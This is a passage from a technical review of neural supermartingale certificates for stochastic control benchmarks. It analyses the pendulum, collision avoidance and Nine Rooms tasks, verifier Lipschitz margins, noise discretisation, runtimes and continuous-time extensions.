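From this corner, the state therefore leaves the diamond with probability at least one half, whatever the action. The same happens at the corner $(0.2, 0)$ of the target, although the definition of stability requires a region that the system cannot leave. The linear system has the same problem at the same corners. The certificate is therefore evidence only that the pendulum reaches the target if it stays inside the larger diamond until then. It cannot show that the pendulum remains in the target.

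With the small noise of the earlier version, a square target would have worked, since a policy can hold the state in $[-0.2, 0.2]^2$, for instance by choosing a new velocity of about $-0.15$ at $x_1 = 0.2$. With the larger noise of the latest version, no policy can guarantee staying in this target. At $x_1 = 0.2$, a policy has to aim for a velocity of $-0.22$ or below to be sure of not increasing the angle, but $-0.18$ or above to be sure of keeping the velocity within the target. A specification that only requires reaching the target is therefore the right one for this much noise.

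Lechner and colleagues also derive bounds on stabilization time and plot them for the pendulum. One bound falls exponentially with time, at a rate that depends on $c$, the largest distance between successive states. But the proof requires a limit on how much the certificate changes per step, and that change can be $L_V$ times as large as $c$, so the stated rate is too fast whenever $L_V$ is above 1.

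Žikelić and colleagues certified 92.1% on the reach-avoid version. The rescaled ranking supermartingale that they used for comparison reached only 47.9%, against 83.4% on the linear system. At 47.9%, the certificate's values on the unsafe states are only 1.9 times its highest value on the initial states, compared with 6 times on the linear system. A likely reason is that the pendulum's unsafe states begin only 0.3 from the initial ones, compared with 1.15 on the linear system, so a function that simply rises with distance from the target increases less between them. The pendulum is therefore the better test of whether a method takes the unsafe set into account during training.

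### A strong motor in a small box

Žikelić and colleagues took the task from OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning environments, and describe their version as more difficult because of the added noise. But they do not discuss that their lighter, shorter rod also makes the task easier. In the original task, the rod has mass 1 and length 1, and the motor can accelerate it by at most 6, while gravity can accelerate it by up to 15. A policy that starts with the rod hanging down therefore has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. In the benchmark, the motor can accelerate the rod by up to 160, over ten times as much as gravity can.

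The difficulty is to avoid pushing too hard. A full action changes the velocity by 8 in one step, while the state space ends at a velocity of 0.7. From rest in the upright position, any action beyond $\pm 0.085$ can move the state outside this space. The clip at $\pm 5$ therefore has no effect under a policy that keeps the system where the certificate applies.

A short formula solves the control problem:

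$$u = -\tfrac{1}{8}\,\big(0.9\,x_2 + 0.75 \sin x_1 + 0.5\,x_1\big).$$

The first two terms cancel the velocity carried over from the previous step and the effect of gravity exactly, which leaves

$$x_2' = -0.5\,x_1 + 0.02\,\omega_2, \qquad x_1' = 0.975\,x_1 + 0.01\,\omega_1 + 0.001\,\omega_2 .$$

The rule keeps the state in the box from every starting point. From an initial angle of at most 0.3, the worst possible noise cannot push the angle beyond $0.011/0.025 = 0.44$, so the pendulum never reaches the unsafe states at 0.6. A long enough run of small disturbances takes it into the target, and such a run eventually occurs, so the true probability of success is 1. Without noise, the pendulum reaches the target in at most 17 steps.

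Several features that make pendulums interesting are missing from this version:

- **Swing-up.** The angle stays within 0.7 radians, or 40 degrees, so no policy ever has to lift the rod from below.
- **Nonlinearity.** On this range $\sin x_1$ differs from $x_1$ by at most 0.056. The difference changes the velocity by at most 0.042 per step, which an action of about 0.005 can offset.
- **Distance.** The target covers 44% of the area of the initial set. From those states the system succeeds before it has moved. A certificate has to cover the worst initial state and gains nothing from this, but a simulation that averages over random starts does.

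The unsafe set is also oddly placed. If the pendulum is released at rest from an angle of 0.3, with no noise and no control, it exceeds the velocity limit of 0.7 on the fourth step, when its angle is only 0.41. It leaves the box without entering the unsafe set. To reach the unsafe set from inside the box, the pendulum has to fall slowly, which takes at least seven steps from an initial state. The benchmark makes sense only if the region outside the box counts as unsafe, or if the policy provably keeps the pendulum inside the box.

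### Why the motor makes checking harder

The grid check allows for how far the next state can move when the current state shifts within a cell. Shifting the angle by $s$ changes the new velocity by up to $0.75s$ and the new angle by up to $1.0375s$. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics for the state is the sum of these coefficients, $L_{f,x} = 1.7875$. Shifting the action by $s$ changes the velocity by $8s$ and the angle by $0.4s$, so $L_{f,u} = 8.4$. For the linear system, the two constants are 1 and 0.95.

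The textbook margin $K = L_V \cdot L_f \cdot (L_\pi + 1)$ uses one constant for both kinds of change, and this constant has to be 8.4. In their implementation, Badings and colleagues separate them:

$$K = L_V \cdot (L_{f,x} + L_{f,u} \cdot L_\pi).$$

For the rule above, which has $L_\pi = 0.156$, the textbook formula gives $K = 9.7\,L_V$ and the split formula gives $K = 3.1\,L_V$. For the linear system with $u = -0.8\,x_1$, the split formula only reduces the coefficient of $L_V$ from 1.8 to 1.76. All four of their verifiers use the split formula, including the baseline. This gives the baseline an advantage over the 2022 verifier, which matters much more on the pendulum than on the linear system.

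Even the split formula is pessimistic. Under the rule, shifting the angle by $s$ moves the next state by only $1.475s$, and shifting the velocity does not move it at all. The bound of 3.1 is twice as large because it adds the effect of the action to that of gravity, even though the action cancels gravity. A check of the closed-loop system as a whole could use cells 2.1 times as wide, and so fewer than a quarter as many.

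Nonlinearity contributes little. A single constant must cover the upright position, where the dynamics are steepest. At an angle of 0.7, the correct value would be 1.60 instead of 1.79, so using a separate constant for each region would make the constant about 10% smaller at the edges.

The trained policies suggest that the learner adapts to the strong motor. At $\rho = 0.999999$, the bound on $L_\pi$ averaged 0.47 on the pendulum and 2.56 on the standard linear layout. Even with such a flat policy, the action accounts for 3.9 of the 5.7 that multiplies $L_V$.

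### Runtimes

As with the linear system, the times are averages in seconds over ten seeds, and a dash means that at least three runs hit the 30-minute limit.

| Verifier | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logRASM, tighter bounds | 77 | 71 | 72 | 85 | 99 | 107 | 137 |
| logRASM | 226 | 229 | 235 | 216 | 221 | 239 | 218 |
| RASM, tighter bounds | 108 | 191 | – | – | – | – | – |
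| baseline | 721 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Tighter Lipschitz bounds cut the time for logRASMs here by a factor of three at low thresholds and by more than a third at the highest, though they made hardly any difference to logRASMs on the standard linear layout. For RASMs at $\rho = 0.8$, they cut the time by nearly a factor of seven. These reductions are plausible because the verifier multiplies any slack in its bound on $L_\pi$ by the constant of 8.4.

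The failure of RASMs is harder to explain. At $\rho = 0.95$, a RASM for the pendulum needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 63. The same verifier succeeded on the standard linear layout, where the minimum is about 870, so the required Lipschitz constant cannot be the whole reason. The number of steps needed to reach the target may again matter. On the pendulum, the motor can move the angle by at most 0.035 per step because of the speed limit of 0.7. Without noise, getting from 0.3 into the target therefore takes at least four steps, compared with one on the standard linear layout. But this only reduces the permitted mesh by a small factor, and Badings and colleagues ran no experiment that would separate the effect of the number of steps from that of instability or the strong motor.

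The pendulum logRASMs are nearly as flat as possible. At $\rho = 0.999999$, their Lipschitz constant must be at least $13.8/0.3 = 46$, and the slower algorithm, LipBaB, placed the average between 67 and 81. On the hard linear layout, LipBaB's lower bound was already 2.7 times the minimum. The verifier's faster method gave 120 for the pendulum, so about a third of that value, or somewhat more, is slack in the bound.

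### Sensitivity to the starting policy

The pendulum was the one benchmark on which Žikelić and colleagues could not repair an undertrained policy. They concluded that their algorithm needs a decent policy to start from.

Badings and colleagues also ran their experiment on the pendulum with different starting policies, again at $\rho = 0.999999$. The starting policies came from PPO, TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C. The reward penalized distance from the upright position and entry into the unsafe set, and gave a bonus for entering the target. For each of the two settings of the learner's loss, the first column of the table gives the weight of the expected-decrease condition and the mesh size.

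| Weight and mesh in the loss | Training steps | TRPO | TQC | SAC | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.0005 | 10,000 | 219* | 206 | – | 196 |
| | 100,000 | – | 279** | 295** | 193* |
| | 1,000,000 | 267* | – | – | – |
| 0.1 and 0.001 | 10,000 | 365 | 652 | 543 | 415 |
| | 100,000 | 427 | 708 | 400 | 447 |
| | 1,000,000 | 525 | 498 | 334 | 496 |

(* One of the ten runs hit the limit. ** Two did.)

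With the heavier weight, five of the twelve combinations failed, three of them after a million training steps. With the lighter weight, all twelve passed but took two to five times the 137 seconds for PPO policies. But on the hard linear layout, the heavier weight always worked and the lighter one failed twice. Badings and colleagues acknowledge that settings that suit every benchmark are difficult to find. A user with a new system would not know in advance which settings to choose, and the headline runtimes exclude the time needed to find them.

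The pendulum's greater sensitivity may again come from the motor. Each additional unit of $L_\pi$ adds $8.4\,L_V$ to the margin on the pendulum, compared with $0.95\,L_V$ on the linear system. PPO training penalised large Lipschitz constants, but training with these four algorithms did not. Long training may also favour steep policies that switch abruptly between pushing left and pushing right. This is a guess because Badings and colleagues do not report the Lipschitz constants of these starting policies.

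### Certificates in continuous time

A real pendulum does not move in steps of 0.05. In continuous time, a stochastic differential equation takes the place of the update rule:

$$dX_t = F(X_t)\,dt + \Sigma(X_t)\,dW_t .$$

The drift $F$ is the direction and speed of motion without noise, with the policy already substituted. The diffusion matrix $\Sigma$ sets the strength of the noise in each state. $W$ is a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous noise, whose change over a period $h$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $h$.

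For the benchmark pendulum, dividing the changes per step by 0.05 and matching the variance of the noise per unit of time gives

$$dx_1 = x_2\,dt + 0.018\,dW_1, \qquad dx_2 = (15 \sin x_1 - 2x_2 + 160u)\,dt + 0.037\,dW_2 .$$

The discrete model's noise coefficients, 0.01 and 0.02, are hard to interpret without its step size, because halving the step while keeping the coefficients fixed would double the noise variance added per second.

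A certificate in continuous time has no next state at which to evaluate it. The condition instead uses the generator, the rate at which the expected value of $V$ changes from a given state:

$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot F(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma(x)\,\Sigma(x)^{\top}\,\nabla^2 V(x)\big).$$

The second term comes from expanding $V$ around $x$ over a short period $h$. The noise has mean zero, so its first-order contribution also has mean zero. The mean of its square is proportional to $h$, the same order as the drift, so the second-order contribution remains. Noise therefore raises the expected value of $V$ where $V$ curves upwards.

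The conditions on initial and unsafe states do not change, and the expected-decrease condition becomes $\mathcal{G}V(x) \le -\varepsilon$ outside the target, wherever $V(x) < \frac{1}{1-\rho}$. The proof also carries over. It first uses Dynkin's formula, which equates the change in the expected value of $V$ up to a stopping time with the expected integral of $\mathcal{G}V$ until then, and then applies Markov's inequality. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) extends neural certificates to this setting. It covers reaching a set, avoiding one, and persistence, which means eventually entering a set and staying there.

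A one-dimensional example shows how much the curvature term can matter. Let $dX = 0.1X\,dt + X\,dW$ with $X_0 > 0$, so that the state grows by 10% per unit of time on average. For $V(x) = x^p$,

$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = \big(0.1\,p + 0.5\,p(p-1)\big)\,x^p .$$

With $p = 2$ the factor is 1.2, and with $p = 1$ it is 0.1, so neither function is a certificate. With $p = 0.5$ the factor is $-0.075$ and the function decreases. At $p = 0.8$ the factor is exactly zero, so the probability of ever growing tenfold is at most $10^{-0.8} \approx 0.16$. Almost every trajectory shrinks towards zero, but a few enormous ones make the average grow, so a function with the wrong curvature cannot be used to show the shrinkage.

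The same term rules out the ReLU networks in the discrete-time papers. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they do not exist. For example, if the system is pure noise, $dX = dW$, and $V(x) = |x|$, then $\mathcal{G}V = 0$ away from zero. A check that skips the kink would wrongly indicate that $V$ never increases on average, but $\mathbb{E}|X_t|$ grows like $\sqrt{t}$ when $X_0 = 0$. A continuous-time certificate therefore needs smooth activation functions or a separate argument for the kinks.

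The continuous-time check does not require an expectation. The discrete-time verifier divides the noise into 144 cells for each state it examines, while the generator is an explicit formula in the derivatives of $V$ at one point. However, the continuous-time verifier has to bound those derivatives over whole regions, and the strong motor puts a factor of 160 in front of the policy.

The logarithmic trick also has a counterpart. If $V = e^W$, the step condition becomes

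$$\mathcal{G}W + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\Sigma^{\top} \nabla W\big\|_2^2 \ \le\ -\varepsilon .$$

The squared term comes from the noise and grows with the square of the slope. For the pendulum at $\rho = 0.999999$, the slope in the angle has to be about 46 on average between the initial and unsafe sets, so the term for the angle noise is about 0.35 per unit of time. Under the short rule above, the pendulum at an angle of 0.3 returns at a speed of about 0.15, which lowers $W$ by 6.9 per unit of time. The noise cancels only 5% of that decrease at this threshold, so it is not what makes the pendulum difficult to verify.

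Wiener noise changes what can be proved because, like Gaussian noise in discrete time, it is unbounded. If its strength is constant, the system cannot be guaranteed to stay in a bounded box, so leaving the box has to count as failure. Staying in a bounded set can be guaranteed only if the noise fades at the edge or the drift grows without limit there.

A proof for one model also does not carry over to the other. The short rule works in both. In continuous time it gives $dx_2 = (-20x_2 - 10x_1)\,dt$ plus noise, and the angle shrinks at nearly the same rate as in the discrete model. Strengthening the rule's reaction to velocity from $0.9\,x_2$ to $2\,x_2$ only adds damping in continuous time, but in discrete time it makes the new velocity $-1.1\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_1$ plus noise. Each correction then overshoots by more than the last, and the pendulum swings out of the box.

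## Navigation in the plane: collision avoidance and nine rooms

In both benchmarks, the state is an agent's position in the plane, and the action moves the agent directly, so the controller doesn't have to account for velocity or gravity. Collision avoidance combines this simple motion with strong noise. Stochastic Nine Rooms has weak noise, but the agent has to pass several walls.

### Collision avoidance

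The state space and the action space are both $[-1, 1]^2$. Let $q = (0, 1)$ be the centre of the top obstacle and $-q$ that of the bottom one. The dynamics of Badings and colleagues are then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,\big(d_2 v_t - (1-d_2)\,q\big) + 0.05\,\omega_t, \qquad v_t = d_1 u_t + (1-d_1)\,q,$$

$$d_1 = \min\big(\tfrac{10}{3}\,\|x_t - q\|_2,\ 1\big), \qquad d_2 = \min\big(\tfrac{10}{3}\,\|x_t + q\|_2,\ 1\big).$$

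Both components of $\omega$ follow the triangular distribution on $[-1, 1]$, as in the linear system.

The factors $d_1$ and $d_2$ measure how much control the agent keeps near each obstacle. When the agent is farther than 0.3 from both centres, $d_1 = d_2 = 1$ and the dynamics reduce to $x' = x + 0.2u + 0.05\,\omega$. Within 0.3 of the top obstacle's centre, $d_1$ falls in proportion to the distance, and a fixed upward push replaces the lost part of the action. At a distance of 0.15, a full downward action just cancels the push. If the agent is any closer, it moves up on average whatever action it takes. The bottom obstacle pushes downwards in the same way.

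The initial states have $0.9 \le |x_1| \le 1$ and $|x_2| \le 0.6$, and the target is $[-0.2, 0.2]^2$. According to Žikelić and colleagues, who introduced the task, the unsafe states are the blocks $[-0.3, 0.3] \times [0.7, 1]$ and $[-0.3, 0.3] \times [-1, -0.7]$. (The later paper garbles this set.)

These blocks contain every state in which the agent has less than full control. An agent that loses control has therefore already failed, and the most distinctive part of the equations has no effect on the true probability of success. Nor do the blocks stand between the start and the target. A policy can simply move each coordinate towards zero, by 0.2 or by whatever distance remains if that is less:

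$$u_i = -\mathrm{clip}(5x_i,\ -1,\ 1).$$

The noise can reduce each step by at most 0.05, so $|x_2|$ never exceeds 0.6 and the agent reaches the target within six steps for every sequence of disturbances. Badings and colleagues trained their initial policies with a loss based only on the distance to the origin. Ignoring the obstacles does no harm here because the agent never has to steer around them.

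The obstacles do make the proof harder. Inside the discs a small change of position changes how much control the agent has, and this raises the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state from 1 to 3. The verifier applies that constant everywhere. At $\rho = 0.999999$ the bound on the trained policies' Lipschitz constant averaged 5.25, so the margin is

$$K = (3 + 0.2 \cdot 5.25)\,L_V \approx 4.05\,L_V .$$

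On cells away from the discs, a constant of $2.05\,L_V$ would be enough. A verifier with a separate constant for each region could make those cells almost twice as wide, so it would need about a quarter as many there.

### Averaging over the noise

A disturbance here can be as large as 0.05, a quarter of a full step of 0.2. For $x_1$ in the linear system, the corresponding values are 0.01 and 0.45. The stronger noise matters mainly because the verifier has to bound an average over it.

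The expected-decrease condition involves $\mathbb{E}[V(x')]$, for which a neural network has no usable formula. Sampling gives only an estimate. The verifier therefore cuts the set of noise values into cells, finds an upper bound on $V$ in each, and weights these bounds by probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(\tilde x, \pi(\tilde x), \omega))\big] \ \le\ \sum_{C} \Pr[\omega \in C] \cdot \sup_{\omega \in C} V(f(\tilde x, \pi(\tilde x), \omega)).$$

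Interval bound propagation supplies the upper bound for each cell. Lechner and colleagues had already used such bounds to check ranking supermartingales.

If one disturbance $\omega$ has the triangular distribution and $V(x') = 1 + 0.5\,\omega$, the true average of $V(x')$ is 1. Dividing $[-1, 1]$ into four equal cells gives them probabilities of $\frac18, \frac38, \frac38$ and $\frac18$. The highest values of $V$ in these cells are 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, so the weighted sum is 1.125. The excess of 0.125 is the slope times half the width of a cell, so using eight cells would halve it.

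Dividing the range of each of $p$ noise variables into $k$ intervals gives $k^p$ noise cells. Halving the excess multiplies this number by $2^p$. For $k = 24$, there are 576 cells with two noise variables, 13,824 with three and 331,776 with four. The verifier repeats the calculation for every state-space cell it checks. On collision avoidance, it starts with up to 40,000 state-space cells, so a single pass processes about 23 million noise cells.

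The excess is at most $L_V$ times the sum of the largest disturbances, divided by $k$, before any slack from interval bound propagation. It can be compared across the two-dimensional benchmarks:

| | Sum of largest disturbances | Noise cells | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.015 | 12² = 144 | $0.0013\,L_V$ |
| Pendulum | 0.031 | 12² = 144 | $0.0026\,L_V$ |
| Collision avoidance, coarser noise grid | 0.1 | 12² = 144 | $0.0083\,L_V$ |
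| Collision avoidance, as tested | 0.1 | 24² = 576 | $0.0042\,L_V$ |

Badings and colleagues increased the number of cells from 144 in the 2022 paper to 576 for collision avoidance because the noise is relatively stronger. Even then, the excess is more than three times that of the linear system. Matching the linear system would take 80 cells per axis, or 6,400 in total. The excess also limits the benefit of a finer state grid, because splitting state-space cells does not reduce it. It is as large as the margin $\tau K$ at a mesh of 0.001.

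Unlike the formula above, the one in the 2022 paper's appendix multiplies each upper bound by the volume of the largest noise cell instead of the probability of the corresponding cell. That is correct for equal cells and noise spread uniformly over a set of volume 1. For triangular noise on $[-1, 1]^2$, the weights would add up to 4 instead of 1. The paper's main text describes probability weights, so the appendix formula is probably a slip in the write-up.

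### Runtimes

As before, the times are averages in seconds and a dash marks a failure.

| Verifier | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logRASM, tighter bounds | 69** | 68 | 81 | 94 | 108 | 122 | 137 |
| logRASM | 107 | 116 | 126 | 147 | 170 | 188 | 227 |
| RASM, tighter bounds | 117 | 152 | 180 | 391 | – | – | – |
| baseline | 252** | – | – | – | – | – | – |

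(** Two of the ten runs hit the 30-minute limit.)

With logRASMs and tighter bounds, collision avoidance takes about as long as the pendulum, although it has four times as many noise cells. This verifier hit the limit only at the lowest threshold, which steepness cannot explain.

RASMs with tighter bounds succeed up to a probability of 0.99 here, compared with 0.9 on the pendulum. At 0.99, a RASM needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 141 because the initial and unsafe states are 0.7 apart. On the pendulum, the same verifier failed at 0.95, where the minimum constant is only 63. Without noise, both systems take at least four steps to reach the target from the worst initial state, so the number of steps cannot explain why RASMs fail at a lower probability on the pendulum. The pendulum's instability and strong motor are more likely causes.

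The 2022 verifier certified 90.4% on collision avoidance. It reached 80.9% after three rounds of its loop when it started from an undertrained policy that it was free to adjust. The rescaled ranking supermartingale gave no bound, though it had given some bound on the other two systems. It probably failed because it has to decrease everywhere outside the target, including inside the obstacles. From $(0, 1)$, the printed dynamics carry the agent out of the state space in one step whatever the action, so no valid certificate exists. The loss of control matters here because the method has no unsafe set with which to exclude those states.

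The equations also differ between the two papers, with $\max(0.33\,\|\cdot\|, 0)$ in the 2022 version and $\min(\frac{10}{3}\|\cdot\|, 1)$ in the later one. Under the earlier formula, control would be weak everywhere, and an agent starting at $(1, -0.6)$ would sink even with a full upward action and the most favourable noise. The earlier formula is almost certainly a misprint, because no policy could have achieved a bound of 90.4% under it.

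Different starting policies caused fewer problems than on the pendulum. Policies from TQC, SAC and A2C all passed in 190 to 276 seconds at $\rho = 0.999999$ with the heavier weight on the expected-decrease condition. With the lighter weight, TQC and SAC policies failed after a million training steps, as they had on the hard linear layout.

### Changing the noise

None of the certificate papers discussed so far varies the noise strength while holding everything else fixed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* comes closest. It takes four pairs of controllers and certificates for collision avoidance and adds state-dependent slips with peak probabilities of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50. But it tests whether a monitor detects that a certificate no longer holds on the running system, and does not compute a certified bound for each noise level.

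Collision avoidance would suit such an experiment well. As long as the largest disturbance is below 0.2, an agent following the rule above makes progress at every step and cannot reach the blocks. Disturbances could therefore become almost four times as large while the true probability of success stayed at 1, so any fall in the certified bound for that rule would come from the verifier. Keeping the excess constant would take up to 16 times as many noise cells.

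**Gaussian and other unbounded noise.** Badings and colleagues assume bounded noise, so a finite number of bounded cells covers it. For unbounded noise with independent components, Žikelić and colleagues replace each disturbance by its percentile, which is uniform on $[0, 1]$. A correlated Gaussian can be rewritten as a combination of independent ones. The outermost cells still cover infinitely long ranges of disturbances. Some of these push the agent out of the state space, where $V$ must be at least $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$. The verifier can cap $V$ at that level, but with 12 equally likely intervals per axis, the outermost cells hold 31% of the probability. At $\rho = 0.9$, they alone add 3.1 to the bound on an expectation that must stay below 1.

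The cells therefore have to be uneven. If the tails begin six standard deviations out, their total probability over two axes is about $4 \cdot 10^{-9}$, and they add only 0.004 at $\rho = 0.999999$. Gaussian noise with the same variance as the triangular noise here would then cover a range $\sqrt6$ times as wide on each axis, which requires six times as many cells of the same width, or about 3,500.

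The tails also limit how low a logRASM $W$ can go. Its exponential can never fall below what they add, so with this cut $W$ has to stay above about −5.5 wherever the verifier checks it. Moving the cut to eight standard deviations lowers that limit to about −20. The agent also always has some chance of leaving the state space, but on collision avoidance this chance is tiny, because after a full push inwards from the edge, only a disturbance of almost ten standard deviations would move the agent back out.

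If the noise varies smoothly with the state, the grid check still works, but with a larger Lipschitz constant. Suppose the largest disturbance in collision avoidance rose from 0.05 to 0.1 over a distance of 0.3. For a fixed $\omega$, this would add at most 1/3 to the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. If $\omega$ were unbounded, no finite constant would exist.

Slipping is less convenient. *Runtime Monitoring* gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and moves 0.01 forwards or slips 0.01 backwards at each step. The probability of a slip is $\frac14 + a\,b(x)$, where $b$ rises from 0 at positions 3 and 7 to 1 at position 5, the steepest part of a hill. For $V(x) = x$ the average decrease per step is

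$$0.005 - 0.02\,a\,b(x).$$

For $0 < a < \frac14$, $V$ remains a ranking supermartingale, but on the hill it decreases by less than the original 0.005 per step. At $a = \frac14$ the decrease vanishes at the steepest point, and for larger $a$, $V$ increases on average around position 5. The robot still arrives with probability 1 as long as $a < \frac34$, but proving this for $a \ge \frac14$ requires a certificate with a different shape.

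One can write the slip as $f(x, u, \omega)$ by drawing $\omega$ uniformly from $[0, 1]$ and letting the robot slip when $\omega$ is below the slip probability. For a fixed $\omega$, a tiny change of position can then turn a step forwards into a slip. The dynamics are therefore no longer Lipschitz continuous, and the standard margin does not apply. The expected value of $V$ still changes smoothly, but a verifier would have to bound it directly.

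The number of noise cells depends on the number of noise variables, which can be smaller than the dimension of the state. In Badings and colleagues' planar robot, two disturbances act on the position and none acts on the third state variable, the speed. Their four-dimensional drone also has two disturbances, which act on the velocities and affect the positions one step later. At 24 cells per axis, the drone would need 576 noise cells, compared with 331,776 if every variable had its own noise.

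Less noise can make a specification harder to satisfy. If a collision avoidance policy wrongly outputs zero on some patch of the plane, an agent on that patch stays there forever when there is no noise. With noise in both coordinates, it eventually drifts off.

### Stochastic Nine Rooms

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, built a benchmark in which the route itself is difficult. The state space $[0, 3]^2$ consists of nine rooms in a three-by-three grid, and the walls between some of them form the unsafe set. The agent starts in $[0.4, 0.6]^2$, at the centre of one corner room, and has to reach $[2.4, 2.6]^2$, at the centre of the opposite corner room.

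An action moves the agent by up to 0.1 along each axis, and the noise is triangular. In the later version from *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025), a disturbance is at most 0.005, a twentieth of a full step. Relative to the action, the noise is a fifth as strong as in collision avoidance.

The 2022 method, which used one policy and one RASM for the entire task, obtained no guarantee at any probability. Part of the trouble was that the policy trained by reinforcement learning for the direct route sometimes steered the agent into a wall, and the loop timed out without repairing the policy. The trip is also long, taking at least 20 steps from the far corner of the initial set even if the agent ignores the walls, so a RASM can drop by at most 0.05 per step on average. The experiment does not establish how much each problem contributed to the failure.

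Žikelić and colleagues then split the task into the edges of a graph. Each vertex is a square at the centre of a room, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one square to another, with its own policy and RASM. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It orders the vertices so that every edge points forwards, and gives the starting vertex a probability of 1.
2. For each edge into the next vertex, it searches for the highest threshold at which the learner-verifier loop succeeds, with a limit of four hours per edge.
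3. It multiplies that threshold by the probability stored for the edge's starting vertex, and keeps the best product for the new vertex.
4. It skips edges from any vertex whose stored probability is already below the threshold for the whole task, because further multiplication can only lower it.

The probabilities multiply because an edge's guarantee holds from every state in its starting square. The next policy succeeds with at least its certified probability wherever in the square the agent arrives, and the new noise is independent of what happened before. The combined controller must remember which edge it is on, so its actions no longer depend only on the current position.

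The table ranks the edges by their verified bounds, with rooms numbered from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$. The last two rows cover the whole trip.

| Certified bound | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 75.1% | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| 74.5% | (2,1) | (2,2) |
| 73.3% | (1,1) | (1,2) |
| 72.3% | (0,0) | (0,1) |
| 72.2% | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| 71.4% | (1,0) | (2,0) |
| 68.5% | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| 61.5% | (0,1) | (2,1) |
| 57.7% | (0,0) | (2,0) |
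| 33.0% | (0,0) | (2,2), combined policies |
| none | (0,0) | (2,2), one policy |

The best route goes through $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$, and multiplying the values for its three edges gives $0.723 \cdot 0.615 \cdot 0.745 \approx 0.33$. The agent never hits a wall on this route in the plotted runs, so the true probability of success may be much higher.

Splitting the task further would not have helped. The direct edge from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ has a bound of 57.7%, while the two shorter edges through $(1,0)$ have a combined bound of 53.6%. Even a short edge seems to reduce the bound by about a quarter, so a good decomposition uses the longest edges that can be verified. Requiring 99% over three edges with equal bounds would mean certifying each at 99.7%.

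### A tighter bound with little room to work

The same paper proves a better bound for certificates that decrease by a fixed proportion, $\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le \gamma V(x)$. Let $\lambda$ be the level of $V$ on unsafe states and $\Delta$ the largest distance the agent can move in a step. Then $V$ can rise by at most $L_V\Delta$ per step, so the agent needs at least

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{\lambda - 1}{L_V\,\Delta} \right\rfloor$$

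steps to reach an unsafe state. By then the expected value of $V$ has shrunk by $\gamma^N$, and the probability of failure is at most $\gamma^N/\lambda$ instead of $1/\lambda$.

To illustrate the gain on Nine Rooms, Žikelić and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_V = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 100$ the bound improves from 99% to 99.87%. But a function with Lipschitz constant 5 can rise from 1 to 100 only over a distance of at least 19.8, and no two points of the state space are more than 6 apart. Even $\lambda = 10$ requires a distance of 1.8, and the rooms are only 1 wide. If the nearest wall is 0.4 from the starting square, $\lambda$ can be at most 3, which gives a bound of 68%, within the range of the verified edges. In general, $N$ cannot exceed the distance to the unsafe set divided by the step size, so the improvement is large only when the unsafe set is many steps away.

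### Reusing certificates when a room changes

Lutz and colleagues returned to Nine Rooms with the newer verifier of Badings and colleagues. They asked what remains of a guarantee if the dynamics change in one room in an unknown way, for example because of a spill that makes the floor slippery. If the original certificate proves $\rho$, and its lowest value in the changed room is $m \ge 1$, then it still proves

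$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\ 1 - \frac1m\right).$$

The argument treats the changed room as unsafe. The certificate already bounds the probability of reaching any state with a value of at least $m$, so the argument does not depend on what happens inside the room. In the paper's example, the certified probability for one edge drops from 0.88 to 0.70 when a neighbouring room changes, so the certificate's lowest value in that room is about 3.3. The rule covers any change to the noise there, including noise that depends on the state.

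The experiments combine nine edges with seven possible changed rooms, over five seeds. Training and verifying a new certificate from scratch, with the changed room as an unsafe set, took 919 seconds on average. VeRecycle reduced the computation by three orders of magnitude. Recombining the old certificates gave an average bound of 0.38 for the whole trip, compared with 0.20 from scratch and 0.42 when retraining started from the old certificate. Retraining had the largest advantage over reuse alone when the changed room was next to the target, with a bound of 0.40 compared with 0.24.

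These bounds are still far below the 0.999999 that the same verifier reached on collision avoidance. The noise is weaker here, and away from the walls the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of only 1 with respect to the state and 0.1 with respect to the action. The gap may instead come from the nearby walls, the longer route, the repeated multiplication, or a threshold search that stopped short of what the verifier could prove. Lutz and colleagues did not test these factors separately.

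## Triple integrator, planar robot and drone: from three to four dimensions

All the systems so far have two state variables. To find the limits of their method, Badings and colleagues also tested a triple integrator and a planar robot, which have three variables each, and a drone, which has four. The noise is again triangular on $[-1, 1]$. Checking a certificate for these systems is much harder than before because the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables, though steering them is not much harder.

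### The growth of the grid

A cell with mesh size $\tau$ is $2\tau/d$ wide along each axis. Covering a box of width $w$ in $d$ dimensions therefore takes

$$\left(\frac{w\,d}{2\tau}\right)^{d}$$

cells. The dimension appears twice in this formula. Each new variable adds an axis to cover, and it also makes the cells narrower along all the other axes.

| | $d$ | Width $w$ | Starting mesh | Cells at the start | Cells at $\tau = 0.01$ | Noise cells | State cells × noise cells at the start |
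|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 144 | 13 million |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 422,000 | 27 million | 216 | 91 million |
| Planar robot | 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 422,000 | 27 million | 144 | 61 million |
| Drone | 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.3 million | 1.6 billion | 144 | 192 million |

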